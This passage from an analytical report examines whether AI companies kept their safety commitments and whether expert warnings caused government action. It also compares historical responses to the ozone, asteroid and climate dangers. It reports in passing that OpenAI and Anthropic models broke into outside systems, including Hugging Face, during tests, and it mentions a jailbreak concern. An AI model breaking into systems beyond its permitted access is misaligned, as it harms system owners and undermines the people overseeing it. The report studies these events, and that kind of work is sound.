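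The index compares OpenAI's old and new wording, but the older sentence is about releasing a model and the newer one is about developing it, so the comparison does not show that OpenAI dropped a promise to halt development. The clause about rivals is much better evidence that OpenAI weakened its commitments.

The index quotes no explanation from Google DeepMind or Meta, so a scorer would need to look for one in the companies' own announcements. Google DeepMind has dropped its promise to stop developing the model, but it still requires an authorized person to judge the remaining risk acceptable before release.

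A company with a weaker promise may still pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, on hold. The company had concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The pause counts as uptake, and is better evidence than the wording of any promise. But OpenAI began a new training run on 28 August, ten days after the report. To score the pause, someone would have to find out whether this was the run that had been on hold and which safeguards OpenAI had added by then.

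### Keeping the original wording

Anthropic changed its policy, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels" of capability. Someone who checked the company's conduct against only the current policy would find no broken promises, because that policy no longer includes the 2023 promise to pause, and the company never reached the point where the strictest safeguards would have applied.

OpenAI originally promised to release only models that scored "medium" risk or below. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk and no longer specifically evaluated how persuasive its models were. Because OpenAI no longer gives models a "medium" score, nobody can use its published ratings to check the original promise. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its risk framework again.

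Anyone tracking a promise should save the following on the day they find it:

- the full document, with its version number, date and web address, and a copy on a public archive that the company doesn't control
- the definitions and exceptions as well as the promise itself
- any announcement that explains the promise, since executives often describe it more firmly than the policy does
- the company's list of changes, if it publishes one

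Companies also rename their frameworks, as Meta did when its Frontier AI Framework became the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second document for meeting legal requirements, and OpenAI describes its voluntary framework as including practices that go beyond the law. The legal and voluntary documents can use the same word differently. In Anthropic's legal document, large-scale harm includes an incident that kills more than 50 people, while "catastrophic risk" in its voluntary policy means something far more extreme, such as a threat to human existence. Someone who confused the two documents could wrongly conclude that the company had broken a promise.

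Each promise then gets two scores, one against the original wording and one against the current wording. If a company passes only the second, the record should include the date of the change and the reason the company gave.

### Twenty percent of OpenAI's computing power

Promises about resources contain a number, so they should be easier to check than promises about future behaviour. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It said that over four years the team would get 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

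The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Leike's complaint fits their account, but only OpenAI's own records could confirm how much compute the team received, so the best entry is "reported as not met".

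Even with those records, a scorer would have to decide what the promise meant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and 1,000 by the fourth year. The promise would then cover 20 units in total. Spread evenly over four years, that is 5 units a year, or half a percent of what the company would have in the fourth year. Many people who heard "20 percent" probably imagined a fifth of everything OpenAI had, which would be 200 units in the fourth year alone. OpenAI could also have left most of the 20 units until the fourth year, so giving the team very little in the first ten months did not prove that the company had broken its promise. After OpenAI dissolved the team, it was much harder to argue that the computing power was still coming.

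A checkable promise of computing power would state the share, what it is a share of, the amount due each year, and who will confirm it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was increasing the computing power for research on how its systems reason and act. Axios reported no amount, and without one nobody can check the promise.

### What companies say and what they lobby for

Lobbying is also part of how companies respond to warnings about AI risk. A company that calls AI dangerous in public but opposes safety bills weakens the response to those warnings, regardless of what it does in its own laboratories.

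This method compares each company's position on bills that match the experts' requests with what its leaders say about the danger. The table uses positions collected by the Future of Life Institute on three state bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, had the strictest requirements for developers. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit.

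| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade group opposed |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance |

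OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. But a year earlier, it had promised the White House that it would use outside experts and share information about risks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators for federal licensing in 2023 but told lawmakers in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

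Companies often answer that they support regulation but want one federal law instead of 50 state ones. This is reasonable, since different rules in every state would be a nuisance, but a company that expects Congress to do nothing could also say it to avoid regulation. The three federal safety bills of 2026 offer a way to test whether a company means it. A company that objected only to having separate state laws should support at least one of these bills or propose something as strong.

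A company can also lobby through others, so the record needs to show who did what. Google and Meta belong to a trade group that opposed SB 315, but a trade group doesn't speak for every member on every bill, so the entry should read "trade group opposed" unless the company publicly agrees or disagrees. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped set up Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including safety testing before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company doesn't directly fund such groups. That makes this Brockman's political activity rather than OpenAI's, though voters and lawmakers may not see much difference. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

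Companies negotiate over bills and may endorse one only after lawmakers have weakened it, so an endorsement doesn't always show support for strong rules. Anthropic helped shape SB 1047 before giving it cautious support, and in 2026 it circulated a federal draft that safety advocates thought was too weak. The entry should therefore record which version of the bill the company endorsed and what changes it had asked for.

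### Can a campaigner grade fairly?

The Future of Life Institute has a reason to want low grades for AI companies, because it campaigns for regulation and published both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to ban superintelligence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming 2025), the press release for the previous edition of the index, quotes the institute's president complaining that US AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants".

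Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raised the same concern about the graders, several of whom are known for worrying about advanced AI. Stuart Russell signed the pause letter. David Krueger initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index quotes him calling the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Another grader, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose graders for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They may have no financial conflicts, but it is harder to accept that their opinions pose no conflict.

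Companies also score higher on two of the 37 indicators for cooperating with the institute, one for endorsing its superintelligence statement and the other for answering its survey. Both are among the ten indicators in the information-sharing area. If the graders weighted those ten equally, these two would be worth at most 0.14 points of the overall score, too little to change the order of the top four. But Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey.

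The graders knew which company they were grading, so they may have been kinder to companies they liked. The institute could reduce this bias by removing the names and rewriting the evidence in neutral language, though experts would probably still recognise Anthropic's policy. A better test would be to give the same evidence to two panels, one with the names and one without, and compare the results. Neither approach would help if the graders were too harsh on every company.

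Publishing each expert's grades would show whether the experts known for their warnings graded more harshly than the others. If three such experts gave a company an average of 1.2 and the other four gave it 2.0, the overall average would be about 1.7, and a reader who distrusted the first three could use 2.0 instead. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may make the experts more candid but prevents this check. A gap between the two groups wouldn't prove bias, since the people who worry most may also know the most. Adding a few graders who doubt the warnings would do more for the index's credibility than publishing the grades, because a company would find it hard to dismiss a D+ from someone who expects AI to turn out fine.

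The objection barely affects the finding about promises to pause, because the evidence for it is the companies' own wording. If someone has kept the old versions, anyone can compare them with the new ones without trusting the graders.

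## Testing whether the warning caused the action

Attributing an action to a warning means establishing that the warning led an institution to act, or to act sooner or do more than it otherwise would have. For example, OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 was close to what experts had been requesting since 2023. But the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, and that alone could explain the pause.

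### What else could explain a safety measure

Five other causes are common, and each tends to leave its own kind of evidence:

- An incident: officials name it, and the measure addresses what went wrong.
- Public opinion: politicians act near elections, starting with what voters complain about most.
- Rivalry with China: the measure restricts foreigners and spares domestic users.
- Industry interest: companies lobby for the measure, or its wording matches their drafts.
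- An earlier plan: a bill or budget with similar content existed before the warning.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, as the political scientist David Collier stresses in *2019 Addendum* (Collier 2019), a short update to his guide to the subject. For example, Amodei's September essay gave the summer's break-ins as a reason to slow down, so a senator who found it persuasive was responding to both a warning and an incident. If neither would have been enough alone, it makes little sense to divide the credit between them by percentage.

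### Four tests of a cause

Process tracing is the search within a single case for evidence that each possible cause would have left behind. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a timeline and then applying four tests:

- Straw in the wind: the evidence makes an explanation a little more or less plausible. A minister mentions the warning in a speech.
- Hoop: an explanation has to pass to survive, but passing proves little. The decision has to come after the warning. California's governor signed two AI safety laws on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. No legislature drafts and passes two laws overnight, so Coxon's warning fails the test, though earlier warnings may pass it.
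- Smoking gun: passing strongly supports an explanation, but failing does little harm, because most causes leave no such evidence. An official drops a plan and writes in a memo that the warning was the reason.
- Doubly decisive: the evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Complete minutes show ministers rejecting a testing institute, hearing the experts, and changing their minds for the reasons the experts gave.

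Doubly decisive evidence is rare, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker tests. Bayes' rule shows how much each one should count:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the warning mattered ÷ chance of it if the warning didn't)

Suppose a scorer starts with a probability of 0.30 that a warning mattered, and then finds an official's private notes from the week of the decision that discuss the warning at length. The scorer would expect such notes in 40 percent of cases where a warning mattered and 5 percent of cases where it didn't, so they are eight times as likely if it mattered. The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of about 3.43, which is a probability of 3.43/4.43, or about 0.77.

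The table applies the same rule to the four tests, again starting from 0.30. The percentages are invented.

| Test | Chance of passing if the warning mattered | Chance of passing if it didn't | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

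The hoop test has a 98 percent pass rate, not 100, because a minister might see a warning before its publication.

The result depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 0.10 would reach only 0.47 after reading the same private notes. An analyst can also easily count the same evidence twice. If two newspapers quote the same official, multiplying the odds by 8 for each article would raise 0.30 to 0.96, even though the second article adds almost nothing. People must still estimate the percentages themselves, but the calculation requires them to state their estimates, so others can see where they disagree.

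### Britain's summit and institute in 2023

The UK government announced its AI safety summit eight days after the extinction statement, so the announcement looks like a quick response. Most of the dates in this table come from a timeline in Verdict (2023), a business technology publication.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Open letter calls for a pause |
| 29 March | UK white paper favours innovation and leaves AI to existing regulators |
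| April | Government sets up an AI taskforce |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and voices regret over his work |
| 19–21 May | G7 leaders call for "guardrails" |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |
| 7 June | Government announces the summit |
| 1–2 November | Summit takes place and the AI Safety Institute launches |

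The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions near the top that dozens of experts had warned of a danger to humanity "last week". But it also cites the G7 talks, the May meeting and the £3.7 billion that AI contributed to the British economy. A government that had already planned a summit would gladly have quoted such a famous warning, so the mention is only weak evidence that the warning caused the summit.

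According to two people with knowledge of the 24 May meeting, cited in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised the visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks. They said he asked why the visitors had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to the summit. But the declaration was published six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it early, since people had to sign before publication, or the sources may have merged two conversations.

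The discrepancy matters because if Sunak issued the invitation on 24 May, the summit was planned before the statement was published. Using the percentages above, the press release raises the probability that the statement led to the summit from 0.30 to 0.39. If a scorer thinks a story about a May invitation is four times as likely if the statement did not lead to the summit, the probability falls from 0.39 to 0.14.

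It is more plausible that the experts' overall concern that spring influenced Sunak. The March white paper expressed little concern about AI, but by 24 May he was discussing existential threats with the companies in private, where he had less to gain from appearing concerned.

In explaining the summit, its organisers emphasised the technology itself. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave evidence to MPs in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4 and had abilities nobody could predict. The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment". A sudden technical advance is therefore a sixth rival cause, but it is hard to separate from the warnings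 because politicians mostly learn from experts what the next models might do.

National ambition also played a part. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the summit as an effort to put Britain at the forefront of work on the risks of AI. Ambition explains why Britain wanted to host the summit better than it explains why the subject was safety rather than investment.

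The institute grew out of the taskforce, which Clifford had helped to design and which already had £100 million in June. Governments seldom find that much money within weeks of an open letter, so an earlier plan best explains the funding. In June the government said the taskforce would "help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", but by November its main task was testing models for dangers. The warnings explain this change better than they explain the funding.

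So expert concern probably shaped what the summit and the institute were for, but the extinction statement probably did not start either of them.

### The American turn in 2026

The most forceful US action of the year came before the summer's break-ins. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had promised to let federal officials test future models before release.

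The dates rule out the later disclosures and the September warnings as causes of this order. The order also let Americans keep using the models, which someone who feared losing control of them would have had no reason to allow, so that explanation fails a hoop test. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop people from using the model to find software flaws. Fear of foreign hackers and rivalry with China both fit the order well.

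An existing dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic could also explain the action. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic also said that other companies' models could find the same flaws. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but government records showing whether officials had tested those models would help determine whether the action was motivated by security concerns or by the dispute.

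Earlier warnings may have contributed. In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Newsday carried a report of a House meeting where Representative Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The administration was considering rules for vetting models by late May, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Congress and the White House were therefore already worried before the summer, and anyone measuring the effect of later events has to count that concern as part of the baseline.

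Starting in July, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 10 August, four weeks before Coxon resigned, 19 House members asked the Speaker for hearings with the companies' chief executives. Their letter (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes the break-ins in detail and calls them a possible "canary in the coal mine". It cites the chief executives' predictions of mass unemployment but no expert warning of extinction. The letter's content is good evidence that the incidents prompted the request.

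Cause and effect are harder to separate in September, when four events fell within five days. Coxon resigned on 8 September, OpenAI began urging congressional offices to pass safety legislation on 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack on 10 September, and Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September.

The most direct evidence that a warning caused action concerns a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. LaCasse relayed a report in which people with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. That would be close to conclusive if the sources were named and had no interest in making the bill look urgent. Five days later, however, aides said the bill built on a similar one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll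 Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Both accounts could be right, since the earlier bill may have supplied much of the content and the resignation may have given the senators a reason to return to it.

The warnings did not produce a law before the midterm elections. Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill by then "would be impossible", and would probably remain so until the new Congress arrived (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the vote was a weak one on electricity costs (News From The States, 2026, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*). That is what one would expect if legislators responded more to household bills than to the risk of extinction.

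Every possible influence on the three December safety bills came before their sponsors presented them. The elections had taken place, and Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had been a major campaign issue across the country. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cited a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails. One of the bills, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, had a predecessor in a draft she and Jay Obernolte published in June, before the break-ins came to light. The timing fits every cause on the list, so only evidence from inside the sponsors' offices could show which ones influenced the bills.

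### Comparing legislators and countries

A before-and-after comparison would greatly overstate Coxon's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that senators made 10 statements a week about catastrophic risk in June and 60 in mid-September. The comparison would attribute the whole increase of 50 to Coxon. If the break-ins had already raised the number to 35 by early September, Coxon could account for at most 25, and even that remainder includes the effects of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's lobbying and the approaching election.

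It is better to compare people who lived through the same news. Suppose experts brief 50 legislators and not another 50, and 20 percent of each group supports mandatory testing at the start. Support then rises to 44 percent in the briefed group and 36 percent in the other. Both groups heard about the break-ins, so the estimated effect of the briefing is the difference between a 24-point rise and a 16-point rise, or 8 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. That is doubtful when experts choose whom to brief, because they tend to choose people who are already interested, but picking the 50 at random would solve this problem.

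Only about a third of the Senate faces voters at each election, so senators on the ballot can be compared with colleagues from the same party who are not. If public opinion drove the activity in autumn 2026, the senators on the ballot should have changed their positions more. If experts' arguments drove it, the two groups should differ little.

Legislators reacted differently to the September warnings, even within one party. Roll Call reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cause America to lose its lead over China. Senator Thom Tillis rejected President Trump's description of the issue as a "hoax", but wanted industry to take the lead. Hawley promoted a bill on government testing. A warning's effect depends on what its audience already believes, and an average for the whole Congress would hide these differences.

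Comparing countries is less useful for finding the effect of an open letter, because the letter reaches every government at once and there is no unexposed country to compare against. Such comparisons can still show what conditions a warning needs to be effective. Countries also copy and compete with each other. For example, the US announced its own AI safety institute at the British summit in November 2023, so the US and British institutes are not independent examples of governments responding to experts.

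### Why the evidence often runs out

Campaigners and their funders have faced this problem for decades. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two long, well-funded American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. Both used similar methods, but health care reform became law in 2010 and the emissions bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mostly luck. If so, an expert warning that policymakers and funders did not act on may have been as well made as one they did.

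Teles and Schmitt also pointed out that after a success, many groups claim to have been decisive, and that all advocates have reasons to overstate their importance. This applies to AI experts who say their letter changed a government's mind. Officials are tempted to understate the influence of such warnings, since a minister may prefer to be remembered for foresight than for yielding to pressure. A scorer should therefore give more weight to accounts that make the people giving them look worse.

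They proposed relying less on formal measurement and more on the trained judgement of people who know the politics well, and judging organisations over many years instead of by single campaigns. Evaluators who replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agreed that the work was hard, but said they could still write down a campaign's assumptions in advance and check them along the way. For AI warnings, that would mean recording which officials the experts expect to persuade, and of what, before publishing the next letter.

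Some influence leaves almost no evidence. When a warning changes how officials see a problem, as Weiss thought research often does, they may not remember where the idea came from. If a warning that mattered would be cited in 30 percent of cases, and one that didn't in 20 percent, finding no citation would lower the probability that the warning mattered only slightly, for example from 0.30 to 0.27. A search for citations will also tend to find ministers who quote a warning for show and miss civil servants whom it influenced.

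### When attribution matters

A scorer who only wants to know whether a government has met a request doesn't need to know why it acted, because uptake depends on what the institution does.

Knowing what caused an action helps people decide what to do next. A foundation choosing between another open letter and private briefings for legislators needs to know which has worked. It also helps predict whether a measure will last, since a government may drop one it adopted to please voters when they lose interest.

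Testing whether the warning caused the action matters most for judging whether institutions can act on a warning alone. In 2026 the clearest demands for oversight came after AI systems had broken into real companies. Waiting for an incident before making policy is tolerable when the first incidents are small. But if the first serious incident could be a catastrophe, governments would have to act on expert warnings alone, and there is little evidence from the United States in 2026 that they do.

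## How governments responded to warnings about ozone, asteroids, climate and pandemics

A government that waits three years to act on a warning may be slow or quick, depending on how long governments usually take. Four earlier expert warnings give some idea. Each is a comparison case, and each has five dates that a scorer can look up:

1. The first prominent expert warning.
2. The first official acknowledgement.
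3. The first public money set aside for the danger.
4. The first binding rule, dated from its adoption.
5. The first measured effect, meaning a fall in the danger or in whatever causes it.

Most of these dates are debatable, especially the first. The intervals between them measure only how long governments took to act, not whether they acted because of the warning.

### Ozone: a rule within four years

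In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. That September they called for an end to CFC releases. Nobody had yet observed any damage, so the warning rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation.

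A US federal task force agreed in 1975 that there was cause for concern. Congress told NASA to study the upper atmosphere, and by 1976 NASA was doing so with dedicated funding. In March 1978, US agencies banned CFCs from most spray cans.

This ban was easy to obey because manufacturers could use propane, butane or a simple pump instead, and many customers had already switched. Refrigerators, foams and industrial solvents had no easy substitute, and a plan to regulate those uses stalled in the early 1980s. By the middle of the decade, growth in those uses had roughly cancelled out the worldwide fall in aerosol use. A scorer who stopped tracking the response in 1978 would have recorded a binding rule that companies obeyed, and missed that the danger was about to start growing again.

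Twenty-eight countries signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. They promised to cooperate on research but did not commit to cutting CFCs, so they did little more than acknowledge Molina and Rowland's request. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987, the first global rule on CFCs, required countries to halve their use of them by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments tightened it repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

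Industry changed its position shortly before the treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation for a decade and had largely shelved its search for substitutes around 1980. In 1986 the American producers' alliance accepted an international limit on growth, and DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A purely American rule would have shifted customers to European rivals, while a global one would bind every producer and create demand for new chemicals that few firms could make. AI companies now make a similar argument for acting together. After a NASA-led panel found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont followed through in March 1988 by promising to stop making CFCs.

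British scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, but Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later wrote that the negotiators set it aside because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. The hole must still have made the public and politicians more anxious. If Benedick is right about the negotiations, though, the treaty is a rare case of governments agreeing to costly limits mainly because of a scientific prediction.

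Chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked around 1993, almost 20 years after the warning. Scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

### Asteroids: a goal without money

In 1991, before the Spaceguard report warned about asteroids, a committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that a large asteroid impact was very unlikely but would be so destructive that preparing for it was "only prudent". The NASA astronomer David Morrison quoted the passage to Congress a decade later (Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*). Congress asked NASA for the study that became known as the Spaceguard report, which Morrison delivered in January 1992 (Morrison (1992)).

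NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* contains a request that is unusually easy to check. According to its summary chapter, about two thousand asteroids more than 1 kilometre wide crossed Earth's orbit, and astronomers knew of fewer than a tenth of them. The workshop behind the report proposed six new telescopes, costing about $50 million to build, that would find 91 percent of the dangerous ones in 25 years. It also gave a schedule for NASA's share of the cost, from $3 million in fiscal 1993 to a peak of $8 million in 1997 and 1998.

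NASA began its survey in 1998 rather than on that schedule, spending about $4 million a year and aiming to find 90 percent of the large asteroids by the end of 2008. Sources disagree about when Congress set this goal. A House hearing document on SpaceRef dates the request to 1994, Morrison dated it to 1995, and NASA JPL's *WISE Revises Numbers of Asteroids Near Earth* describes a goal agreed with Congress in 1998. Most likely, Congress asked first and NASA committed itself later, since a NASA official, Carl Pilcher, promised a House subcommittee in May 1998 to finish within ten years (also on SpaceRef). The measured response time is therefore two years or six, depending on which event counts as the start of the response.

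By 2002 astronomers had found more than half of the large asteroids. Morrison told Congress that this had cut the risk of an unforeseen catastrophic impact by more than a factor of two. Finding an asteroid gives decades of notice if it is on course to hit Earth. NASA narrowly missed the 2008 deadline and announced in 2011 that astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93 percent. The estimate had just come down from about 1,000, but 911 would have met the goal under either estimate.

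NASA achieved most of the result with less equipment than the workshop had asked for, and in about half the time. A scorer who checked only whether the six telescopes existed would have recorded a failure.

The second goal went much worse. In 2005 Congress directed NASA to find, by 2020, 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which are big enough to destroy a city. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) found that the administration had not budgeted, and Congress had not approved, any new money for this, and that NASA had made little progress in five years. According to *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says*, NASA estimated the cost at $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years. It was spending less than $4 million a year.

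The table's figures up to 2019 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). The figures for 2024 and for 2026 onward come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Planetary defence budget, $ million | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, 2009 | 3.3, 3.7 | Time on ground telescopes |
| 2010, 2011 | 5.8, 7.8 | The same; NASA had requested 20.8 for 2011 |
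| 2012, 2013 | 20.4, 20.5 | A larger search, partly to find asteroids that astronauts could visit |
| 2014, 2015 | 40.5, 40.0 | The same, plus a plan to move a small asteroid near the Moon |
| 2016, 2017, 2018 | 50, 60, 76 | First work on DART, a test of deflecting an asteroid |
| 2019 | 157 | DART took 98 |
| 2023 | 138 | Early work on NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids |
| 2024 | 297 | NEO Surveyor took 256 |
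| 2026 (request) | 304 | NEO Surveyor, 266 |
| 2027 (projection) | 346 | NEO Surveyor, 306 |
| 2028, 2029, 2030 (projections) | 81, 84, 74 | NEO Surveyor's costs fall after launch |

Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a group that lobbies for space exploration, does not credit the warnings for this growth. The arguments for searching were no better in 2011 than in 2005. But by then the Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA cited that plan when it asked for more money. The meteor that injured more than a thousand people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 can't explain the doubling in 2014 either, because the White House had already settled its budget request. Dreier thinks Congress took an interest in DART partly because a Maryland laboratory needed a new project.

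The warnings very likely still played a part, since without them NASA would have had no asteroid programme to expand. But for about five years a law, a deadline and a well-known danger were not enough to get the programme funded, and it grew when it became useful to people with other goals.

Almost all of the 77 percent fall projected for 2028 comes from the end of NEO Surveyor's construction, so it does not show that the government is losing interest. Without that telescope, the budget rises from $41 million to $44 million. Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). For 2027, a House committee proposed at least $283.7 million, which AGU, the society of Earth and space scientists, said would keep the launch on schedule (AGU, 2026, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). In October,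 NASA was still assembling the spacecraft (NASA, 2026).

By April 2025, astronomers had found about 45 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across. US law had required 90 percent by 2020. The NASA inspector general's 2025 report, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, found that delays and funding limits had raised the cost of the NEO Surveyor space telescope from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved its launch from 2026 to 2028. The telescope needs 10 to 12 years of observation to reach 90 percent, so the survey would finish around 2040, some 20 years late. The report also found that NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant.

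The 2005 law is a weak binding rule because NASA faces no penalty if it misses the target. The law falls short of level 4 on a strict reading of the response scale.

### Climate: many policies, few large effects

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could noticeably change the climate by 2000. Johnson had already told Congress in February, briefly and mildly, that the gas was building up, so here too the acknowledgement came before the warning.

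The remedy the advisers discussed in their 1965 warning was spreading reflective particles over the oceans. They did not ask anyone to burn less coal or oil, so the number of years from 1965 to the first limits on emissions does not measure how long governments took to follow their advice.

By 1978 the US Department of Energy was funding a research programme on carbon dioxide. Ten years later, two events in the same month drew much more attention to the subject. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had already begun, and an international conference in Toronto called on countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Emissions instead rose by about a third between 1988 and 2005.

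Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990. Under the 1992 climate convention, countries had to report their emissions, but rich countries only had to "aim" at returning them to 1990 levels. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol was the first climate treaty with binding limits, but they applied only to rich countries, and the US never ratified it.

Governments have adopted thousands of climate policies since then, which makes it possible to ask how many of them worked. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined about 1,500 policies, counting both new measures and the tightening of old ones, in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. Most evaluations start from a policy and look for its effect. They started from the emissions:

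1. They split each country's emissions into buildings, electricity, industry and transport.
2. They predicted each series from economic growth, population, weather and the country's own trend, and compared it with a group of similar countries.
3. A statistical search then looked for sudden drops that these factors did not explain, without being told when any policy began.
4. They checked whether the government had adopted or tightened a policy within two years of each drop.

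Researchers found 69 large drops in emissions, averaging 19 percent, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. Those 63 drops cut emissions by a total of 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. For comparison, the United Nations estimated that by 2030 annual emissions would be 23 billion tonnes too high to meet the world's climate goals.

Dividing 63 by 1,500 doesn't give the share of climate policies that work, which would be 4 percent. About 70 percent of the matched drops had two or more policies behind them, so more than 63 policies contributed. The method also can't detect an effect smaller than about 4.5 to 13 percent, depending on the case. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London called the study the most sophisticated to date, but objected that it misses "thousands of smaller efforts" whose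 effects add up.

The study could also be too generous. Spread over 41 countries and four sectors, 1,500 policies comes to about nine per sector in 25 years. If governments adopted them at random times, a window of two years either side of any date would contain at least one policy about 77 percent of the time:

expected number in the window = 9.15 × 4/25 ≈ 1.46

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−1.46) ≈ 0.77

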